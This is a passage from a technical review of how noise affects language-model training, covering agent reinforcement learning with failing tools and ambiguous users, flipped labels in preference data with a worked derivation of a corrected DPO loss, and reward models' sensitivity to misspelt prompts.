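| Trained without noise | 28.6 | 13.3 | 15.3 | 87.1 | 62.2 | 24.9 |
| Trained with noise | 29.3 | 20.5 | 8.8 | 88.2 | 67.1 | 21.1 |

Training without noise raised the agent's scores on noisy tasks as well as clean ones, so it did not remove robustness in any sense that matters to a user. The gap widened because noisy scores rose only about two fifths as much as clean scores (7.0 points against 18.6 on VitaBench, and 3.4 against 8.3 on Tau2Bench). With noise in training, noisy scores rose about three quarters as much as clean scores on VitaBench and nearly nine tenths as much on Tau2Bench, and clean scores were no lower than after training without noise. This is good evidence for the weak claim, that clean data fails to add robustness the agent could have had.

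The small Qwen model's noisy score, by contrast, fell after clean reinforcement learning. This may be because LongCat practised in environments that answered every call. Even when all the tools worked, it would have received error messages after its own mistakes and learned to carry on. The small model's training involved no running tools, so it had no such practice. If this is right, an agent can learn a fair amount about recovery in a clean environment, as long as the environment responds to what it does.

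### NoisyAgent

LongCat's report gives few details of how its developers added the noise. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe a similar method, NoisyAgent, more fully in *Learning to Act under Noise*. They trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. As in the user-simulator experiments, training favours attempts that did better than others at the same task. NoisyAgent changes this training in three ways.

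First, at most half of the attempts at each task include noise. Before a noisy attempt, another model may make the simulated user ambiguous, inconsistent or long-winded. During the attempt, that model may replace a tool's output with an error, a truncated record, misleading information or a lot of irrelevant detail.

Second, NoisyAgent compares each attempt only with others made under the same conditions. An attempt with reward r gets the weight

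A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its own group, clean or noisy. Suppose three of four clean attempts succeed and one of four noisy attempts does. Compared within their groups, each clean success gets a weight of 0.58 and the noisy success gets 1.73. A clean failure gets −1.73 and a noisy one −0.58. If all eight attempts formed one group, every success would get 1 and every failure −1. Separate groups therefore give more credit for succeeding when the tools misbehave and a smaller penalty for failing then.

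Third, training starts with no noise, and the program increases the noise only when the agent's success rate in noisy attempts comes within 5 percentage points of its rate in clean ones. Each time that happens, the program raises both the share of noisy attempts and their difficulty.

Chen and colleagues tested the trained models on six kinds of task from the two benchmark families that the LongCat developers used. Averaged over the six, the 8-billion-parameter model's noisy score rose from 14.9 to 22.1 with clean reinforcement learning and to 25.9 with NoisyAgent. The larger model's noisy score rose from 21.5 to 27.5 with clean reinforcement learning and to 32.1 with NoisyAgent. Clean scores were also 1 to 2 points higher with NoisyAgent than with clean training. As with LongCat, clean training raised the noisy scores but widened the gap between clean and noisy scores, in this case by 1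 or 2 points.

Under noise, the smaller NoisyAgent model made 11.4 tool calls per conversation on shop tasks, compared with 13.7 after clean reinforcement learning, and wrote about twice as much to the user. So persistence in retrying can't fully explain robustness, at least in long tasks. In one example, a customer wants to return a keyboard and a mouse while the tools intermittently fail. The untrained model finds both orders, gets the customer's confirmation and then starts recommending desk lamps, while the trained model returns both items. In 78 percent of 23 tasks that only the trained model solved, the untrained model had gathered everything it needed but never took the decisive action.

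### Why noise in every attempt did harm

The researchers removed parts of NoisyAgent one at a time and tested the 8-billion-parameter model on food-delivery tasks.

| Version | Clean score | Noisy score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.75 | 11.75 | 2.00 |
| Clean reinforcement learning | 21.25 | 16.00 | 5.25 |
| Noise in every attempt | 14.75 | 13.25 | 1.50 |
| Mixed attempts, fixed level of noise | 21.50 | 20.00 | 1.50 |
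| Full method | 22.25 | 21.50 | 0.75 |

Putting noise in every attempt cut the noisy score from 21.5 to 13.25 and removed nearly all the benefit of training. The resulting model's clean and noisy scores differ by only 1.5 points, but a user would be better off with the cleanly trained model, even though it has the widest gap in the table. Increasing the noise gradually matters much less. It accounts for 1.5 points, or six attempts out of 400 if each of 100 tasks was tried four times, which is consistent with the scores.

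The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no such harm when all its training examples contained disturbances. No experiment explains the difference, but several reasons are plausible.

- **Luck.** The small model's disturbances were part of the prompt, so all four of its attempts at a task faced the same one. In NoisyAgent each noisy attempt meets its own random failures. Two attempts can make equally good decisions and get different rewards because a tool failed at a worse moment in one of them, and training then discourages good behaviour. Clean attempts at the same task give a steadier signal, which disappears when every attempt is noisy.
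- **Difficulty.** The small model had to produce one correct response and could earn part of the reward for correct formatting. A delivery task takes many steps, and the untrained model solved only 18 percent of the noisy ones at least once in four tries. When every attempt at a task fails, NoisyAgent discards the task, because it has nothing to compare. Adding noise everywhere probably left fewer useful tasks.
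- **The schedule.** NoisyAgent decides when to increase the noise by comparing noisy attempts with clean ones. Without clean attempts it can't make that comparison, so this version may have lost the gradual increase as well.

A developer could easily test the first explanation by giving every attempt at a task the same failures at the same points. If luck was the problem, training with noise in every attempt should then work much better.

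### How similar the training noise is to the test noise

NoisyAgent's scores under noise come from *AgentNoiseBench*, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built from categories of fault they found in logs of real interactions. Its tool faults are failures, incomplete responses, wrong or misleading content and redundant information, and NoisyAgent trains on almost exactly the same ones. The test therefore shows that an agent can learn to handle the kinds of noise it trained on, much as Belinkov and Bisk's translation systems did. Those systems failed on other kinds of noise, and nobody has tested NoisyAgent on kinds it didn't train on.

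The two papers also share several authors, some of whom work at Meituan, the Chinese company that developed LongCat, so their agreement with the LongCat results is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated teams would be. An appendix to *Learning to Act under Noise* lists the two test benchmarks as the source of the training tasks, although the main text describes the tasks as synthetic. If the models had practised on test tasks, all the scores after training would be too high, but that wouldn't explain why noisy training beat clean training, since both used the same tasks.

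The noise in the test is harsher than ordinary noise. Wang and colleagues had a language model write it and tuned that model's instructions to hurt a strong reference agent's performance as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. On customer-service tasks, GPT-5.2, a leading model at the time but since superseded, fell from 81 percent to 72 with noisy users and to 61 with noisy tools. All the models they tested lost more from noisy tools than from noisy users on these tasks. On VitaBench, the two kinds of noise often lowered scores by about the same amount, and GPT-5.2 fell from 53 to 45 with either. Language models also play the noisy users, and role-played users differ a good deal from real ones.

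### Retrying, switching and stopping

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), an unrelated team at Amazon, reached similar conclusions with a different design in *BENCH2ROBUST*. They point out that when failures are random, blind retrying can look like skill because the failure happened to go away. They therefore fixed in advance what each task required. In some tasks retrying can work, in others one tool stays blocked and the agent has to switch to an equivalent, and in the rest nothing can work and the agent should stop and pass the problem on.

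Calls also fail at random 40 percent of the time, within limits on the number of failures per task. Six kinds of failure produce an error message, and three silently return partial, outdated or wrong data. Across seven models and ten groups of tasks, performance fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 points. The only rise was in a group of just 50 tasks, so it could easily be chance.

They then trained two Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning on 937 shop tasks with such failures, and tested them on 402 others. They also tried giving the agent a prompt with notes on how often tasks recovered after each kind of error from each tool, which tools can replace which, and when to retry, check or stop.

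| Version | 4B, clean | 4B, noisy | 8B, clean | 8B, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3 | 20.1 | 58.3 | 33.3 |
| Trained with failures | 64.5 | 26.4 | 56.8 | 37.4 |
| Notes, no training | 65.3 | 36.9 | 57.2 | 39.3 |
| Both | 63.9 | 40.8 | 59.4 | 41.4 |

Training with failures raised the smaller model's noisy score by 6.3 points and left its clean score unchanged. The team didn't train a version without failures for comparison. But if the model had just become better at shop tasks, its clean score should have risen too, so the failures probably caused the gain. The noisy score rose much less on other tests, by 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a general test of function calling.

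The notes alone helped more than training did, by 16.8 points for the smaller model and 6.0 for the larger. This resembles the earlier finding that correcting a prompt can work better than training a model to tolerate the prompt's errors. The table does not show that the program updated the notes after each task according to whether the benchmark had scored the task a success. A travel company would need another way to tell whether each conversation had ended well.

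*BENCH2ROBUST* includes impossible tasks in training but leaves them out of the main test, because the underlying benchmarks give no credit for stopping. It also adds no reward for stopping, since an agent might learn to earn it by giving up early. An agent that repeatedly sends a customer's expired login to the booking system could therefore do well in most of these experiments, while one that asks the customer to log in again could score zero.

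## Clean prompts and wrong labels in preference data

Preference data can contain wrong labels, just as a test does when it scores a sensible question as a failure. Suppose the travel company collects two answers to "can u move my fligt to tusday", one that finds the booking and one that apologizes for not understanding. The misspelt prompt is input noise. If the annotator accidentally clicks on the apology, the pair also has label noise. Researchers have studied label noise in much more detail than input noise.

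### From a preference to a trained assistant

The older way to use preferences is to train a reward model R on them first. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a less-preferred answer y⁻, training lowers the loss

−log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻))

The assistant then learns by reinforcement learning to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the model it started as, π₀. A known formula gives the best possible assistant π under that penalty:

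π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to skip the reward model. Solving the formula for R gives

R(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for both answers, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss introduced earlier, L = −log σ(m), with

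m = β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)]

The margin m is positive when training has raised the probability of the preferred answer by a larger factor than the probability of the other answer. If β is 0.1 and training has made the preferred answer 20 times as likely and the other answer half as likely, m is about 0.37 and the loss is 0.53, down from 0.69 at the start. With the label swapped, the same model would have a loss of 0.89.

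### What flipped labels cost

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collected published error rates for preference labels. Crowd workers were wrong in 19 to 37 percent of cases on one benchmark, and model judges and reward models had similar error rates. The team then trained a small T5 model with DPO on summaries and dialogue, treating a larger reward model's preferences as correct and adding errors at a controlled rate. Up to about 30 percent wrong labels, each additional 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate against the model before DPO by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, each additional 10 points lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half of the comparisons with 45 percent wrong labels, and fell below half only when the labels were random.

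Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, randomly flipped some of the labels in 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. The model trained with 10 percent of labels flipped won 45.9 percent of the time against the same model trained on unflipped labels. With 30 percent flipped, it won 34.5 percent of the time.

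Label flips that follow a pattern can do far more damage than random ones, though the amount varies a great deal between datasets. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) made the chance of a flip depend on features of the pair, such as the length of the answers. On a dataset with a large gap in quality between the two answers, flipping 10 percent of the labels cut a small model's win rate against its starting point from 87 to 34 percent. On UltraFeedback, flipping 10 percent cut the win rate from 67 to 60 percent, and with 30 percent flipped it was 65 percent.

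A developer could easily miss this damage. In the first of those datasets, the model's accuracy at telling the better answer from the worse one fell only from 98.9 to 93.5 percent while its win rate collapsed. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found the same with reward models. Swapping 10 percent of the labels lowered a small model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, but swapping about 16 percent halved its average reward margin. Halving a 2-billion-parameter model's margin took about 33 percent.

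Some algebra explains why accuracy holds up. If the better answer deserves to win with probability p and a share e of labels are flipped at random, it appears to win with probability

p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p), so p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

The preference probability moves closer to 0.5 but stays on the same side of it. With p = 0.9 and e = 0.3, p′ is 0.66. The model still picks the right answer, but the difference in reward falls from 2.2 to about 0.7.

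In Wu's experiment, the benefit of having the reward model pick the best of 64 answers declined as the share of swapped labels rose, and disappeared at 50 percent. Shrinkage alone wouldn't cause this, because the choice depends only on how the answers are ranked. The ranking must therefore have got worse too, perhaps because answers from one model are closer in quality than the pairs in the accuracy test. The corrupted models also relied more on length, with the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rising from 0.16 to 0.39.

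It also matters which labels are wrong. Wu found that swapping the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the lowest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the 30 percent with the highest margins left it largely intact. Gao and colleagues found that errors falling mostly on close pairs did no more harm than errors spread at random. The results may be compatible, because the labels on Gao's close pairs were wrong nearly half the time, so they partly cancelled out, whereas Wu reversed every label in the low-margin group.

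All these experiments add errors to labels that already contain some. For instance, Wu reports that UltraFeedback was released with a scoring bug and that fixing it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. If 20 percent of the labels are wrong to begin with and the researchers flip a random 20 percent, the share of wrong labels becomes 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 percent.

### A loss that allows for flips

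If a developer knows the share of flipped labels, e, a different loss can cancel their effect on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed it and called it robust DPO. Write L⁺ for the DPO loss on the true order of a pair and L⁻ for the loss on the reverse order. The aim is a new loss that equals A when the recorded label is right and B when it is wrong, and whose average is the clean loss:

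(1 − e)A + eB = L⁺

The same must hold if the true order is the other way round, which swaps the roles:

(1 − e)B + eA = L⁻

Multiplying the first equation by (1 − e) and the second by e, then subtracting, removes B. Since (1 − e)² − e² = 1 − 2e, the result is

A = [(1 − e)L⁺ − eL⁻] / (1 − 2e)

B has the same form with L⁺ and L⁻ exchanged. Nobody needs to know which labels are wrong, because in both cases the rule is to take (1 − e) times the loss on the recorded order, subtract e times the loss on the reversed order, and divide by (1 − 2e). To check the average, put A and B back into the first equation:

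{(1 − e)[(1 − e)L⁺ − eL⁻] + e[(1 − e)L⁻ − eL⁺]} / (1 − 2e) = (1 − 2e)L⁺ / (1 − 2e) = L⁺

The L⁻ terms cancel, which leaves the clean loss.

With e = 0.2, the weights are 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 on the recorded order and −0.2/0.6 = −0.33 on the reversed one. For a pair with a true margin of 1, L⁺ is 0.313 and L⁻ is 1.313. The corrected loss is −0.02 if the label is right and 1.65 if it is wrong. Since labels are right 80% of the time, the corrected loss averages 0.313, which equals L⁺, the loss on the correct order. The ordinary DPO loss would average 0.513.

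As e approaches 0.5, the weights grow without bound. At 0.45 they are 5.5 and −4.5, so small chance variations in the data have large effects. At 0.5 the labels contain no information, and the formula divides by zero. In the analysis by Chowdhury and colleagues, reaching a given quality takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many examples as with clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many when 20 percent of the labels are flipped, 25 times at 40 percent and 100 times at 45 percent.

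Developers rarely know e. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by cross-validation, which presumably works best if the developer has checked some pairs by hand. A wrong guess leaves the loss biased. If the true rate is 0.1 and the developer assumes 0.2, the average loss becomes 1.17L⁺ − 0.17L⁻, which rewards overconfidence.

### Does the correction work?

In the original tests, a GPT-2 model learned to write positive film reviews from preference data with 40 percent of the labels flipped. It earned an average reward of 0.88 with DPO and 0.99 with the corrected loss, which matched the result with clean labels. Using the correction to train a separate reward model raised the result of reinforcement learning from 0.78 to 0.94. But the task was narrow, and the team had kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality.

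The table shows its results in the newer experiment, where Luo and colleagues gave it the true flip rate. The figures are win rates against DPO on unflipped labels. "Smoothed DPO" is an earlier method that adds e times the reversed loss instead of subtracting it. The last two methods evaluate each pair separately.

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
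| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Corrected loss | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| Smoothed DPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The corrected loss undid only part of the damage from the flips. One likely reason is that its guarantee holds on average over many similar pairs, while a language model can memorize individual pairs. For a recorded margin m, the corrected loss equals the DPO loss minus e·m/(1 − 2e), so it keeps falling without limit as the margin grows. A model that can fit each pair separately can therefore keep lowering the loss by increasing the margin on every pair, including those with wrong labels. When the flips depended on the pair, the correction helped considerably on one of Xu and colleagues' datasets, but did worse than plain DPO on UltraFeedback at every flip rate.

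RW-DPO, the method that Luo and colleagues propose, gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1 and lowers it when the partly trained model's preference strongly contradicts the label. Its win rate didn't fall as more labels were flipped. It isn't clear that it succeeded by finding the wrong labels, because it flagged only about 30 percent of the flipped pairs, along with 11 to 13 percent of the others. PLC-DPO did equally well, although its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than they would have by chance. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been flipped, perhaps because they correct errors already in UltraFeedback or improve training in some other way.

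Even the best such method would misjudge some labels. When a label is as likely to be flipped as not, the best possible guess about whether it was flipped is wrong 10 percent of the time if the better answer would win 90 percent of the time, and 40 percent of the time if it would win 60 percent of the time. Discarding close pairs instead helped Gao and colleagues when errors were concentrated in those pairs, even at a threshold that removed more than half the data. It did not help against random flips, and they measured closeness with the reward model that defined the ground truth, which a developer wouldn't have.

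### Wrong rewards for checkable answers

In reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, a wrong label is a wrong reference answer or a faulty test. Recent papers disagree about how much this matters. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30 percent replaced, test scores stayed close to those from clean training in most of seven combinations of model and subject. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports losses of up to 11.4 percent, which grow with the share of wrong answers. On one set of problems, a model trained only on wrong answers did about as well as its base model with one attempt per problem but worse with several. It also did worse than a model rewarded only for using the right format.

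The papers may disagree partly because they tested different ranges of noise, since a small drop in performance at 30 percent noise is compatible with a large one near 100 percent. The results also depend on the model. In the more optimistic paper, a Llama model earned nearly the same training reward however many answers were wrong, so it learned wrong answers as readily as right ones. Models whose training reward levelled off quickly on clean data were generally less robust.

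*Rate or Fate?* (2026) separates false positives, where a wrong solution is rewarded, from false negatives, where a right one isn't, and examines whether learning collapses beyond some threshold. A simple calculation suggests that the threshold is where the two error rates add up to 1. If a checker rewards wrong solutions with probability f and rejects right ones with probability g, the average reward is 1 − g for right solutions and f for wrong ones, so training favours right solutions as long as f + g is below 1. With f = 0.1 and g = 0.2, the difference in average reward is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect checker, so learning is slower but still favours right solutions.

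This assumes that errors are random. But a wrong reference answer is wrong every time the model attempts that problem, and its effect depends on whether the model ever produces it. If training compares several attempts at the same problem and none reaches the wrong answer, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the wrong answer is a common mistake, training rewards the mistake. The more optimistic paper used common mistakes as its replacement answers, which makes its result more impressive.

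The corrected loss doesn't carry over easily from preferences to reasoning tasks. A preference has only two possible labels, so one number is enough to describe the noise. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that reasoning tasks have an open set of possible wrong answers, so methods that estimate how often one label turns into another don't suit them.

### Reward models and misspelt prompts

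A reward model may also misjudge answers to messy prompts. Wu and colleagues tested ten reward models on *reWordBench*, and keyboard typos changed accuracy by anywhere from a gain of 6 points to a loss of 17. Rewording often did more harm than typos. One 8-billion-parameter model lost 4 points with typos and 16 with paraphrases. But *reWordBench* alters the answers as well as the prompts, and a reward model might reasonably score a misspelt answer differently.

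In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) changed the prompt alone and measured each reward model's confidence, σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)), on ordinary chat questions before and after the change. Random character errors significantly lowered the confidence of 11 of the 26 models, by 0.20 to 0.39 standard deviations of the change. Adding an irrelevant web address to the end of the prompt affected 13 models. Translating the answers into another language affected 22, so changes to the answer matter more. Typos in the prompt had no significant effect on the three general chat models that acted as judges.

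A typo that lowered both answers' scores equally would leave this confidence unchanged, so the test doesn't provide the missing evidence on quality filters.

To make a reward model steadier, Wu and colleagues had another model paraphrase each training answer y as ỹ and added a penalty for scoring the two differently:

(R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))²

where s is the human score and α was usually 10. Accuracy on altered chat examples rose from 78.3 to 82.6 percent, and accuracy on the originals fell from 93.6 to 90.5. By the break-even formula, this is worth it if more than about 42 percent of inputs resemble the altered ones. The benefit extended to many kinds of change that the model hadn't trained on, typos included, but on safety questions the new model did worse on both versions. It was nevertheless the better guide for an assistant. When the two reward models selected answers,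 a judge preferred the steadier one's choices in up to 59 percent of cases, even though the prompts were unaltered. An assistant's answers vary in wording whatever the prompt looks like, which may be why.

So paraphrasing the answers fixed part of the fault. Wu and colleagues also tried paraphrasing the prompts, but they say only that this worked less well in preliminary experiments.

### How the assistant would learn the fault

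In the formula for the best possible assistant, training multiplies the odds of answer A over answer B by exp([R(x, A) − R(x, B)]/β). Suppose β is 0.5, A is the answer that finds the booking, and B is the apology. If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1 after a clean prompt, training multiplies the odds of A over B by about 7.4. If typos in the prompt lead the reward model to misjudge the answers and score them 1 and 1.5, the factor is 0.37, and the assistant would learn to shift toward the apology when customers make typos.

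Zang and colleagues looked for such an effect with ten reward models. They used each one to train two assistants from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one in a clean setting and one with altered prompts and more varied answers. The more easily disturbed the reward model was, the worse the second assistant did against the first, with a rank correlation of −0.88. This correlation is strong for ten models, but the prompts and answers changed together, so the altered prompts may account for only part of it.

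The assistant can learn this fault directly only if its training includes messy prompts. A developer who uses only clean prompts avoids the problem, but the assistant then gets no practice with typos. The developer can get around this by adding typos to clean prompts with a script and keeping the originals. The assistant can then answer the misspelt prompt x̃ while the reward model scores that answer against the clean prompt x. The same method works for DPO if the judge compares two answers to the clean prompt and the assistant trains on the misspelt prompt with the same answers and label.

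### An experiment that needs no new labels

None of the label-flip studies varied the prompts. The brief test with paraphrased prompts comes closest to an experiment on prompt quality with the labels held fixed. There is therefore little experimental evidence on whether clean prompts in preference data make an assistant brittle, or whether more varied prompts would help.

The three-way comparison described at the start, between models trained on tidy, corrupted and more varied prompts, would address both questions if it used DPO. The tidy and corrupted datasets would have the same answers and labels, and the varied one would need labels of similar accuracy. The corruption should not change which answer is better, which rules out cutting off the end of a request. The experiments on corrupted instructions suggest that the tidy and corrupted prompts may well produce similar models. Comparing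 those two would take little work, because a script can misspell the prompts and the existing labels still apply.
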